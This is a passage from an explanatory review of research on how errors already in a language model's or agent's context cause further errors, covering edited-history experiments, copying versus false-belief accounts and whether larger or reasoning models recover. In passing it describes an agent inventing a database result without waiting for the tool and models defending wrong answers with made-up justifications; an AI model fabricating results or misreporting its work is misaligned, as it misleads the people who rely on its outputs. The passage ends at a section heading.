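When an agent fails a task and tries again, the failed attempt often stays in its context. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models this with two error rates. Each attempt has $T$ steps. The error rate per step is $\varepsilon_0$ on the first attempt and a higher $\varepsilon_1$ on every later one, so an attempt succeeds with probability $p_0 = (1-\varepsilon_0)^T$ or $p_1 = (1-\varepsilon_1)^T$. The chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

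$$1 - (1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$$

Yang applied the formula to published results for Verdent, a coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Verdent solved 76.1% of the issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three (pass@3). If the attempts were independent, pass@3 would be 98.6%, which is 17.4 points too high. Yang's model matches the real figure only if the chance of success drops from 76.1% on the first attempt to 11.3% on each retry. With eight steps per attempt, the error rate per step then rises 7.1-fold, from 3.4% to 23.9%.

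Yang reports a fitting error below 0.001, but the model has one free parameter and one number to match, so a close fit was guaranteed. The ratio also depends on the assumed number of steps per attempt. With the same data, it is 3.7 for a single step and approaches 8.0 for very long attempts. Yang takes Verdent's phrase "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" to mean that the failed attempts stayed in the context, but the phrase doesn't establish that.

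Differences in difficulty between issues could explain the whole gap. If Verdent had a 93.7% chance of solving 81.2% of the issues on each attempt and could never solve the rest, independent attempts would produce both published figures. Yang's comparisons make this explanation more plausible. Two other coding agents, USEagent and OpenHands, started each retry afresh, so no failed attempt could contaminate the next. Assuming independence still overestimated their success within five attempts by 37.2 and 34.9 points, and Yang attributes those gaps to task difficulty. The 7.1 is therefore how large the effect of contamination would have to be if it were the only cause.

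## Measuring the effect by editing the agent's history

In ordinary runs, errors cluster in hard tasks, so it is difficult to tell whether one error caused the next. An experimenter can test this by giving a model the same task several times and changing only the earlier answers in its context. Sinha and colleagues (ICLR 2026) did this with a simple arithmetic task. They inserted wrong answers into the model's own turns but did not insert fabricated observations.

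### The running-sum task

The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the user sends one word. The model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running sum that starts at zero, and replies with only the new sum. The user chooses the words, so the model has nothing to plan, and it needs no outside knowledge because the dictionary stays in its context.

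In the sample prompt that Sinha and colleagues published, "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64. Suppose the user sends these three words and the model makes a mistake on the second:

| Turn | Word | Value | True sum | Model's answer | Is the update right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 | Yes |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 75 | No, 88 − 31 is 57 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | 11 | Yes, 75 − 64 is 11 |

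This run has failed from turn 2 onward when measured by task accuracy, but turn 3 is a success when measured by turn accuracy because the model correctly updated the sum it had.

The wide range of values makes it unlikely that a second mistake will cancel the first by accident. Sinha and colleagues also kept the words short and the numbers to two digits, to avoid errors caused by how a model splits text into tokens. Each run had its own values and random sequence of words, and every model received the same runs. They used 100 runs for each of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, two families of open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

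All but the two smallest models got the first turn right in every run. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A constant per-turn accuracy would have to be below 95.5% to produce that drop.

The first turn is easier than the rest because the sum starts at zero and the model only has to copy a value from the dictionary. A perfect first turn therefore doesn't show that a model can add. Sinha and colleagues tested looking up values and adding pairs of numbers separately, and found that models did both almost perfectly, even over many turns. When the user sent the numbers directly and the model only had to keep the running sum, accuracy was much better than on the full task but still declined slowly. They conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of the sum while also looking up values.

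### Separating longer context from earlier errors

Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. This could be because the context gets longer, and models tend to use long contexts less reliably, or because of self-conditioning.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a formula for the first explanation, for tasks in which a model has to keep track of a changing state:

$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma \frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}}$$

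Here $\epsilon_0$ is the error rate at the start, $d$ is the number of steps so far, $L_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of steps over which the model can still make good use of what it wrote earlier, and $\gamma$ sets how fast errors increase. The formula does not include earlier mistakes, so the error rate it gives rises even in a run that has had no mistakes. The paper also found that an error at one step made an error at the next more likely. In an unedited run, both effects can occur at once.

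Sinha and colleagues separated them by writing the history themselves. To repeat the experiment for turn 100:

1. Create a dictionary and a sequence of 100 words, and calculate the true sum after each word.
2. Put the instructions and the dictionary at the start of the context, followed by the first 99 words as user messages.
3. After each word, insert an answer as though the model had written it, in exactly the format the model would use. In a healed history, every answer is correct. Otherwise, make a chosen share of them wrong. This share is the induced error rate.
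4. Send the hundredth word and let the model answer.
5. Repeat with the same dictionaries and words at other error rates, and compare the turn accuracy at turn 100.

As a made-up example, suppose a model scores 100% at turn 1, 90% at turn 100 with a healed history, and 65% at turn 100 when half the earlier answers are wrong. Self-conditioning can't explain the first 10-point drop, because the healed history contains no errors. The further 25-point drop comes from the wrong answers rather than the length of the context, because the two histories have the same number of turns and differ only in their answers.

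The second comparison is cleaner than the first because the arithmetic also gets harder between turn 1 and turn 100. By turn 100 the sum usually has at least three digits, so some of the 10 points might be due to larger numbers rather than a longer context.

The format in step 3 matters because a model can be sensitive to small changes in layout. On Serval's record-numbering task, Qwen3-8B made no mistakes in 8,000 steps. With a block of irrelevant text before each record, it lost count in all 20 runs, although the added text made the context only about 14% longer at step 100. If an experimenter's planted answers looked different from the model's own, that difference could cause errors whether or not the answers were right.

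### Scoring from the sum the model has

The score at turn 100 must account for the planted errors. At an induced error rate of 50%, the answer at turn 99 is wrong in about half of the runs, so a model that adds perfectly would score only about 50% against the true sum. Turn accuracy avoids this problem by measuring whether the model correctly updates the previous answer, even if that answer is wrong.

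The same distinction matters in more realistic work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long data-analysis sessions and classifies the turns they get wrong. Depending on the model, 52% to 69% of the failures were of kinds specific to long sessions. In the largest group, which turn accuracy would count as successes, the agent did the current step correctly but started from a wrong intermediate result.

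This way of scoring can count the best possible response as an error. If a model notices that the sum at turn 99 is wrong, adds up all the words again and gives the true total, turn accuracy marks it wrong because the new total doesn't follow from the old one. Such corrections are probably rare in non-reasoning models, which Sinha and colleagues told to answer immediately. An experimenter can avoid the problem by always leaving the answer at turn 99 correct, so that updating it correctly gives the true sum.

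### The result for non-reasoning models

Both explanations were partly right. With a healed history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as Sinha and colleagues raised the induced error rate.

The effect is clearest in three much larger non-reasoning models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. With a healed history, they were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100, so a context of that length caused them little trouble. Their accuracy still dropped when the history contained errors. Larger size therefore did not prevent self-conditioning, although reasoning models given the same test did not self-condition.

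This is surprising because the model needs only the sum at turn 99 and the value of the new word to answer at turn 100. The other 98 planted answers are irrelevant to the task, yet their errors evidently affect what it writes.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. With 100 runs, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Sinha and colleagues used 20 to 50 runs for the largest models because of the cost, and with 20 runs the standard error is 9 points. The difference in accuracy between two neighbouring error rates could easily be noise, but a steady decline over the whole range is much harder to explain as noise.

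It also matters that they kept the number of turns fixed. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) instead let the context grow with the number of errors. They asked three small open models the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, each time inserting the same wrong answer as the model's reply. Accuracy fell by 10% to 42% after one wrong reply and by 24% to 62% after five. This fits with self-conditioning, but five wrong replies also make the context longer than one does. Separating the effect of the errors from the effect of length would take a matching set of histories with five harmless replies.

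### Choosing the errors to plant

An "error rate of 25%" can mean two things in this task. The experimenter might replace a quarter of the answers with wrong numbers and leave the rest equal to the true sum. About 44% of the updates are then wrong, because an update is right only if the answers before and after it are both right ($0.75^2 \approx 0.56$). Alternatively, the experimenter might make a quarter of the updates wrong and carry each mistake forward, so that after about ten turns almost none of the answers equal the true sum. The second kind of history looks more like a real run, in which the model continues from its own mistakes. Anyone comparing two studies needs to know which kind each one used.

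The wrong numbers can be random or plausible. If the running total is 88 and "coach" is worth −31, a model might well answer 119 by adding 31 instead of subtracting it, but would hardly ever answer −412. Sinha and colleagues do not explain in their paper how they chose the wrong numbers, so anyone repeating the experiment should take the method from their released code.

Plausible errors are probably harder to reject. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes a test in which a model judged wrong answers to 1,929 questions and could then change them. The prompt attributed the answers to a "candidate". The model changed 99% of the answers that belonged to a different question, 93% of those on topic but clearly wrong, and 75% of the plausible ones. An experiment that uses only wildly implausible numbers may therefore underestimate how often a model would accept the kind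 of mistake it makes itself.

Random errors can still lower accuracy. For mathematics and coding problems, Nam and colleagues planted the model's own most common mistake, which they found by sampling the model many times. For multiple-choice questions, they planted a randomly chosen wrong option, and accuracy also fell. After five planted mistakes on a set of graduate-level science questions, between 65% and 94% of the models' wrong answers were the planted option, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three wrong options. A model can repeat the planted answer here because the question stays the same. In the running-sum task, the correct answer changes nearly every turn, so an old answer is seldom a plausible mistake.

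### Planted errors and natural ones

The main advantage of planting errors is that the experimenter decides which runs get them. But the model did not make the planted errors, and might treat its own differently.

Nam and colleagues found some evidence that it matters whether a mistake was planted or the model's own. They trained small models on contexts with planted mistakes, and the models became much better at answering correctly despite such mistakes. But the training did not reliably help them improve on their own failed attempts. One reason is that a model may not know how to solve a problem it failed naturally, even if it can solve the problems where failures were planted.

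Another approach is to remove parts of a real history. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used conversations in which a user reveals a task a piece at a time. They replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by an average of 0.027 over 2,973 conversations with five models.

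This edit also shortens the context, so they repeated it for 264 conversations, writing "Acknowledged" enough times to match the length of each original reply. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short version, which suggests that the shorter context did not cause the improvement. But the edit removes correct replies along with wrong ones, so it measures whether the model's replies did more harm than good overall, not how much of the harm came from errors.

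Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it got the whole task at once. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, while more than half of the replacements made no difference. They tried about six replacements per conversation, all in conversations that had gone badly, so a few of the improvements may be luck. The method is still useful to investigators because it can point to a particular reply in a particular run.

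*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) also provides direct evidence, from a causal test on complete responses that a model had generated, with no planted errors. It attributes the growing unreliability within a response to self-conditioning. The errors are false statements in prose, not wrong sums, which is some reason to think the effect isn't limited to artificial histories of numbers.

### Format errors and separate scores

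A model can also fail the running-sum task by giving its answer in the wrong format. Sinha and colleagues required a single whole number between two tags and counted anything else as an error. Most models broke this rule in about 10% of their answers, and Qwen3-8B broke it more often. It tended to write the whole calculation between the tags, such as "39 + 51 = 90". The arithmetic in this example is right, but the experiment did not allow models to show their working.

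Format errors could distort the result in either direction. If they became more common as the planted errors increased, they would look like worse arithmetic. They also leave no clear number for scoring the next turn. Every planted answer in an edited history has the right format, so the model sees 99 correctly formatted examples, more than it would see if the history included its own format errors. It is safest to report format errors separately at each induced error rate.

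A single score can hide which part of a task is going wrong. At each step of Serval's task, the model had to number a record, add two integers and recognise any record it had seen before. The original scoring program gave each line only one label, and a wrong record number took priority over wrong arithmetic. Once the model lost count, the program labelled every later line as a counting error, so the results no longer showed any mistakes in addition. Serval replaced this program with one that scored each part independently.

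Under the new scoring, in runs without added text, the chance of a first mistake in recognising repeated records rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% in the second 200, while the count stayed perfect. The rate also rose among steps with no earlier error of any kind, from 3 mistakes in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, and earlier errors cannot have caused those mistakes. The estimate is rough because there were only five later mistakes. The later repeats were also harder, because some of the original records were up to 300 steps back.

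Unlike Sinha and colleagues' running sum, Serval's count stayed accurate, but the count was much easier to maintain. The model only had to add one each time, with no value to look up.

### What the task leaves out

In the running-sum task, the dictionary and the user's words serve as observations, and they are always correct. The closest equivalent to the sales agent's invented total would be an invented dictionary value. An experimenter could test this by moving the dictionary into a tool, adding a fabricated lookup result to the history, and checking whether the model used it or called the tool again.

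The number of errors also differs. An agent that invents one figure in a hundred steps has an error rate of 1%. The experiment shows that accuracy falls as errors fill up the history, which is some reason to worry about an agent that has been making errors for a long time. It is much weaker evidence that one invented figure would make the agent's later arithmetic worse.

The task is also artificial, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. Each turn has exactly one right answer, whereas an agent on a real task can choose among many actions and may have several good plans. The researchers consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks. They also describe self-conditioning as a property of the models they tested, which further training might change.

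Finally, the task has no environment. Pakhomov and colleagues object that the experiment therefore can't separate the agent's record from the state of the world. A wrong sum exists only in the context, so correcting the text corrects the whole error. But rewriting the sales agent's history to show the right budget would leave the wrong budget in the file.

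## Finding out whether copying or false belief does the damage

Experiments that edit an agent's history show that earlier errors can cause later ones, but they don't show how, and the right repair depends on how. If a wrong figure does harm because the agent tends to copy text already in its history, removing or rewording that text should help. But if the agent believes the figure and reasons from it, whatever it has already worked out from the figure is wrong too and also needs correcting.

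The copying explanation is that text already in the context makes similar text more likely, whether or not the earlier text is true. The false-belief explanation is that the model takes a false statement as a premise and reasons correctly from it. "Belief" here only means that the model's output treats the statement as true. Sinha and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that a history of errors makes the model drift toward "a personality that makes errors".

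| Explanation | What should follow a wrong entry | Example from the sales report |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The same text, or text in the same pattern | The agent writes 48,210 again |
| False belief | New statements that would be right if the entry were true | The agent calculates growth of 14.8% |
| Error-prone speaker | New mistakes that don't follow from the entry | The agent divides by the wrong total and gets 12.9% |

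The three explanations can act together, and one output may fit more than one of them. For example, an agent that puts 48,210 in its draft may be copying a number or reporting what it believes is the sales total. The running-sum result fits the third explanation best, because neither repeating old sums nor correctly updating wrong ones is likely to account for it.

### How models continue patterns

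A language model can learn a task from examples in its context without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. After seeing a few film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", for instance, it will label the next one. It can learn from wrong labels in the same way.

Part of this ability comes from attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described a type called an induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If the context contains "total sales 48,210" and the model has just written "total sales" again, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and makes 48,210 more likely to come next. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the head into a circuit that finds the match and a circuit that copies what followed it, and neither depends on whether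 the number is true.

Repetition can also reinforce itself. Gumaan cites a 2022 paper by Xu and colleagues, who found that each further copy of a sentence in the context makes the model more likely to repeat it again.

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found attention heads that copy wrong answers. They gave models up to 40 examples of a classification task in which each category always had the same wrong label. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, increasingly picked the wrong label that the examples used, and after 40 examples it did so about twice as often as at the start. A confused model would have picked wrong labels at random. Removing five of the copying heads, about 1% of the total, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect examples, and made almost no difference when the examples were correct.

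They also read off the model's prediction partway through its computation. When the examples were wrong, these early predictions were more accurate than the final output, so later layers apparently replaced a better answer. Most of the accuracy gap remained after they removed the five heads, so those heads are only part of the explanation.

Models can continue a rule as well as repeat a string. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies additions in which every answer is one too high, such as 2 + 2 = 5. To continue this pattern, a model has to add one to the correct answer of a new sum, and the paper finds attention heads that contribute to this. If copying includes continuing a rule, it can produce wrong numbers that appear nowhere in the context, which makes it harder to distinguish from the other two explanations.

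### Separating a failed call from its error message

Gumaan measured copying in agents that had just made a failed tool call. The six models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They worked in a simulated office with twelve tools for tasks such as finding contacts and writing files. Gumaan made the failing calls by editing correct ones, for example by dropping a required argument, so that every model faced the same errors. The tool then returned an accurate error message.

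An error message should make the agent less likely to repeat the call. Gumaan's "corrective gain" measures whether it does. Let $C$ be the context before the attempt, $a$ the failing call and $o_{\text{err}}$ the error message. The gain compares the probability of writing $a$ before the attempt with the probability of writing it again afterwards:

$$G = \ln P(a \mid C) - \ln P(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{err}}))$$

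If $G$ is positive, the record of the failure discourages the call. If $G$ is negative, the record makes the same call more likely.

The record adds two things to the context, the text of the call and the news that it failed. To separate them, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral reply, $o_{\text{neut}}$, which acknowledged the call without saying how it went. The change then splits into two terms:

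$$-G = \underbrace{\ln \frac{P(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{neut}}))}{P(a \mid C)}}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\ln \frac{P(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{err}}))}{P(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{neut}}))}}_{\text{meaning}}$$

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of writing a certain call. The chance rises to 16% when the context already contains the call and a neutral reply, and to 20% when the reply is an error message instead. The copying term is ln(16/2) = 2.08 and the meaning term is ln(20/16) = 0.22, so $G$ is −2.30 and copying accounts for 90% of the increase in log probability. If the error message had instead halved the chance from 16% to 8%, the meaning term would be −0.69. The model would have responded correctly to the message, but $G$ would still be negative, at −1.39.

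In the office tasks, $G$ was negative for all six models and averaged −17.4. The copying term averaged 14.5, or 83% of the total, and the meaning term 2.8. A change of 17.4 in the logarithm makes the exact call about 35 million times as likely, though from a very low starting point, since any particular string of 50 or 60 characters is extremely unlikely.

Gumaan therefore also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. Averaged over the six models, the failed call's share of the probability among these four rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. This share isn't the chance that an agent would repeat the call. When Gumaan took the most likely token at every position, the models reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the attempt. The two smallest models did so in more than 40% of cases, while Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B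 never did.

Three of the models also took a program-repair test, with failing Python functions and the interpreter's real error messages. The error messages did push the models slightly away from the failed code, but having the code in the context had a far larger effect. So the models' problem wasn't simply that they couldn't read error messages.

The copying term includes anything that the presence of the call does to the model, and Gumaan did not look for induction heads inside it. But several controls fit copying well:

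- Shortening the error message, or adding a hint about the right argument, made no measurable difference to the chance of a repeat.
- Quoting the failed call inside the error message, so that it appeared twice, raised the log-probability of a repeat by 0.71.
- A second failure of the same call raised it by 3.33, and the total rise after a third was 4.03. This resembles the self-reinforcing repetition that Xu and colleagues described.
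- When the context recorded a different failed call, the log-probability of the original one was 13.7 lower than in the standard setup. A failure of any kind was therefore not enough to produce the full effect.

Gumaan also tried telling the models that the failed call had succeeded. On average, they were only slightly less likely to repeat it than after an error message. This is weak evidence that they ignored the message, because an agent also has no reason to repeat a call that succeeded.

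The effect also appeared when an agent made its own mistakes. Qwen2.5-0.5B attempted 24 office tasks, and 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failed action from the same run. In one run, it tried the same failing file write five times in a row. But an agent can repeat a mistake without copying it, because whatever prompted the mistake the first time is still in the context. Gumaan found that deleting the failed call increased repetition in this model, which always chose its most likely next token.

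In small models that had a true record of a failed call, copying accounted for 83% of the rise in the chance of repeating that call. Nothing in the record was false, so the experiment did not test the false-belief explanation. We therefore can't use the 83% to estimate how much of the harm from an invented sales total would come from copying.

### Models that defend a wrong answer

The results of an older experiment fit the false-belief explanation better. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. These questions take several steps to work out, but the models nearly always began their replies with "Yes" or "No". That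 first answer was often wrong, and the models then went on to justify it.

For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745. (13 × 745 is 9685, and 9677 is prime.) When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9677, GPT-4 said no. ChatGPT recognized 67.37% of the false claims in its own explanations in this way, and GPT-4 recognized 87.03%. Zhang and colleagues confirmed both figures in the 2024 version of the paper and added a third model, LLaMA2-70B-chat, which recognized 94%. These percentages cover only false claims, so they don't show how often the models would have rejected true ones.

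Zhang and colleagues call this "hallucination snowballing" and attribute it to models learning to write continuations that are consistent with the earlier text. Copying a string from the context can't explain the factorization the model gave to support "not prime", because "13 × 745" wasn't in the context.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering greatly improved their accuracy but did not eliminate snowballing. For example, ChatGPT counted three flights from a city that had two, and in the next step it chose the flight that didn't exist. On average, about 95% of the cases GPT-4 still got wrong contained a snowballed claim.

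A model that produces such results may treat its wrong answer as true while it writes, or it may represent the answer as false and defend it anyway. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tried to find out which. They collected wrong answers that models could recognize as wrong when asked separately, put each answer back as the start of the model's reply, and let the model continue. The three main models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, took back between 1.5% and 25.8% of these answers.

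Yang and Jia then trained a probe, a simple classifier of a model's internal activity, on other question sets to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On the models' own answers, the probe was poor at identifying mistakes but much better at predicting which answers the models would take back. The models mostly kept answers that the probe classified as correct, even when they were wrong. This suggests that a model can represent its own mistake as true while writing it, even though it would reject the same claim in a new conversation.

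They also changed the internal activity directly. Pushing it toward "incorrect" at the end of an answer made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, including correct ones. Pushing it toward "correct" reduced retractions to almost zero. This is stronger evidence than the probe alone because it shows the internal state affects what the model writes next. The models were fairly small and did not reason before answering, and their wrong answers were claims about people, not tool call results.

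Models can also follow a false claim over contrary evidence in the context. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images. When the conversation contained a false description, open models' performance fell by at least 31%, even though the image was still available.

Models may also show less uncertainty about later errors. In the long factual answers that *Reliability Scales Inversely* examined, a false claim made the next claim 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be false, depending on the model. A common way to detect invented claims is to sample several answers and measure how much their meanings differ. These scores were 28% to 34% lower for later false claims in a chain than for the first. An investigator who relies on the model's own uncertainty may therefore catch the first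 false claim but miss the ones that follow from it.

### A counter that stays ten too high

Qwen3-8B carried Serval's planted counting error forward in all 20 runs. Either copying or false belief could explain this. In a second version, Serval planted the same error but put an exact reminder, "last valid counter = N", before every later message. All 20 runs then returned to the correct count within two steps.

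So the model could use the correct value when it was available, and otherwise continued from its own wrong value. Before the experiment, Serval had named the first outcome "pattern continuation supported", but later wrote that this name over-interprets the result. The model may have taken its last count as correct, followed a rule to add one to the previous number, or continued a familiar-looking sequence, and all three would give the same output. The instructions also asked for a running count, so adding one to the previous number was the normal way to do the task.

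The reminder may have worked by correcting a false belief, or by putting another number right before the message for the agent to continue from, so its success doesn't settle the matter either. Telling these explanations apart would take a task in which continuing the number pattern and reasoning from the stated count lead to different answers.

A follow-up experiment rules out one simple explanation, that any extra text of the same length as the reminder would have helped. Serval again put irrelevant text before every message, this time in shorter runs, and the model lost count in 15 of 20. Adding the exact reminder prevented every counting error, but with neutral text of the same length, 19 of 20 runs still had errors.

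Serval gave the reminder only once, just after the first error, in 15 runs that had an error to correct. In five of them the count never became right again, in four it stayed right to the end, and in four it recovered for a while and then went wrong again. The other two runs recovered only briefly or ended too soon to judge. One correct statement was therefore often not enough. This might mean that the model was continuing its own lines, or that it gave its own count more weight than the reminder.

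### Evidence for an error-prone speaker

Testing the third explanation requires questions whose answers don't depend on the earlier mistakes. A LessWrong post, *Research Report: Incorrectness Cascades (Corrected)*, describes such a test with GPT-3.5. The model had to choose between two words to complete a simple statement, such as "Apples are (red/blue)". The experimenter put up to ten other questions with wrong answers in the history, then asked a new question.

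With ten wrong answers in the history, the model got the new question wrong about 70% of the time under most of the instructions tested. The error rate rose above 10% only with three or more wrong answers. Under instructions to be as accurate as it had been before, the model erred more than 90% of the time after four wrong answers. The post contrasts this with a 2022 paper by Burns and colleagues, who found most of their models robust to false answers in the context.

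The model couldn't have reached these answers by reasoning from the earlier ones, since the color of apples has nothing to do with the other questions. But it may have learned the rule "choose the false option" from the history, where every answer followed it. In that case the result is in-context learning, as with the wrong labels in the experiment by Halawi and colleagues, and the "speaker" is just a convenient description of it. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that in-context learning and self-conditioning both come from the model's tendency to write the most likely continuation.

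An ordinary agent run gives much weaker evidence for such a rule because most of its entries are correct. One invented sales total, for example, gives the agent little reason to continue as a careless accountant would.

### What each explanation implies for an invented figure

None of these experiments planted an observation that the agent had invented, so applying their results to the sales report is an inference. Copying makes 48,210 more likely to appear again wherever the agent needs a sales total. The agent might also copy the form of step 2, where it wrote a query and its result in one output without waiting for the tool, when it writes its next query. If so, one invented result could lead the agent to invent others about unrelated figures.

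Copying doesn't explain most of the damage in the report. The growth figure of 14.8% and the budget of 4,821 appear nowhere in the context until the agent calculates them. If a harness prevented the agent from writing "48,210" again, the budget would still be wrong. False belief explains both numbers, because they are what a competent agent would calculate if sales were 48,210. Greater skill at arithmetic would only make the agent calculate the wrong budget more reliably.

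A fabricated result also becomes harder to detect as the agent uses it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed 346 planted errors through four agents that wrote financial analyses one after another. The false figures turned into calculations, then into prose, and finally into approved conclusions. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors at the first stage and 50.9% at the last. A single agent's work can go through the same changes without any handoffs. Once a false figure has been reworded as "strong growth this quarter", an investigator has no number to search for.

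Models can sometimes recover when their context is damaged. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled words in questions and found that models could often still answer correctly. However, in their tests the correct answer could be recovered from the rest of the text, unlike the real sales total.

An adaptation of Gumaan's design could test whether copying or false belief causes this kind of error. The experimenter would insert the same invented total into every run and change only the note beside it, such as "returned by the database" or "estimate, query not run". If the agent treats the total as a premise, the "estimate" note should make it calculate growth from that total less often, or run the query first. If the note makes no difference, the presence of the number matters more than what the context says about its source. The experimenter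 would need to count separately the repeats of 48,210, the calculations based on it, and unrelated mistakes, because a single error rate would combine all three.

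## Testing whether larger and reasoning models recover

A different model might have handled the sales report better in any of three ways. It might have avoided the error by waiting for the database to reply. It might have resisted the error, so that the invented total did not make further mistakes more likely. Or it might have recovered by noticing that the query never ran, running it, and correcting the budget file and the email. A model can improve at one of these without improving at the others, and most published tests measure only one or two.

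In the edited-history test, accuracy with a healed history measures how well a model avoids errors, and the further drop in accuracy when errors are planted measures how well it resists them. Turn accuracy doesn't measure recovery, so recovery needs a different test. None of the studies below planted a tool result that the agent itself had invented, so they cover only related kinds of error.

### Size and the running sum

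Larger models are better at avoiding errors. In unedited runs, Sinha and colleagues found that horizon length grew with model size in both the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and showed no sign of levelling off, though they tested at most four sizes per family, too few to fit a scaling law. The growth is a little surprising because nearly all the models could do a single turn perfectly. One possible reason is that a large model contains several internal circuits for the same operation, and the circuits' mistakes partly cancel. The researchers tried to imitate this by sampling Gemma3-12B many times at each turn and taking the most common answer, but this helped only slightly.

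With a healed history, accuracy at turn 100 also rose with model size. But even models that did well over 100 turns got steadily worse when the task ran longer.

Size did not help models resist errors. The three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect with a healed history, but their accuracy still declined as planted errors increased. One figure caption in the paper states that larger size *increases* self-conditioning, while the main text claims only that it doesn't reduce it. The main text's claim is safer, because a model that starts near 100% has further to fall than one that starts at 60%, so a bigger drop need not mean that it is more sensitive to errors.

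The size of the drop is also hard to interpret in *PHRBench* (2026), which puts hallucinated statements into a model's context before it answers a question. Going from the 1.5-billion to the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 raised accuracy without the hallucinations by 27.6%, but the loss they caused doubled to 8.0%. Proprietary models lost 11.0% on average, more than open models did. The paper calls this a "strong-model trap". But suppose a small model falls from 40% to 36% and a large one from 80% to 72%. The large model has lost twice as many points, yet each has lost a tenth of its correct answers, and the large one is still right twice as often. Comparing two models therefore requires both the size of the drop and the accuracy that remains.

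### Reasoning and the running sum

Reasoning before answering helps a model avoid errors. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could process in one turn while still giving the right sum at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Among models that could reason, larger ones still lasted for more turns when given ten words per turn.

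The researchers repeated the edited-history test on Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on. Unexpectedly, the models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable whatever the induced error rate, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

They suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models pursue the task instead of writing the most likely continuation of the context. Or the models may have worked out each answer more independently because the harness removed the reasoning text from earlier turns. Both conditions held in every run with a reasoning model, so the results can't separate the two explanations. Non-reasoning models also self-conditioned less when the harness kept only the most recent turns. This shows that the content of the history matters, but it doesn't test the second explanation, because the harness removed wrong answers rather than reasoning.

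Prompting ordinary models to reason did not make them recover. The researchers told Gemma3 models to "think step by step", but the models soon stopped doing so if the history showed only bare answers, so the researchers had to leave the earlier reasoning in the context. When they changed only the final answers, the reasoning contradicted the planted errors, so they also tried histories with reasoning written by a program. With both kinds of history, accuracy fell as the induced error rate rose.

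*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer line. A model with 3 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer in 56% of cases, and one with 8 billion did so in about 65%. At those sizes, correct reasoning in the context only partly protected the models from adopting a false conclusion.

It is also unclear how the Qwen3 reasoning models stayed accurate. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers. Taken literally, this means that the models added up all the words again from the dictionary. A planted sum couldn't mislead a model that did this, but turn accuracy starts from the previous answer, so the model's correct total would count as a mistake. With every earlier answer wrong, it would score close to zero. Either the models started from the last sum without mentioning it, or this test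 was scored differently. Adding everything up again wouldn't help the sales agent, which doesn't have the correct inputs in its context.

A model that resists errors isn't necessarily good at correcting them. In a separate test, the researchers told models to check the previous sum at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, because they often failed at the check and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while recalculating. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the long checks filled the context, and accuracy then collapsed.

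The wording of the paper's main claim has changed. The first version's abstract says that recent thinking models "do not self-condition". The ICLR version's abstract says that thinking "mitigates" the effect, though a heading in that version still says that it "fixes" it. Later papers may repeat the stronger claim, as Serval does when it describes thinking mode as removing self-conditioning. "Mitigates" fits the evidence better, because the edited-history result for reasoning models comes from one model family on one arithmetic task.

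### When the model sees the same question again

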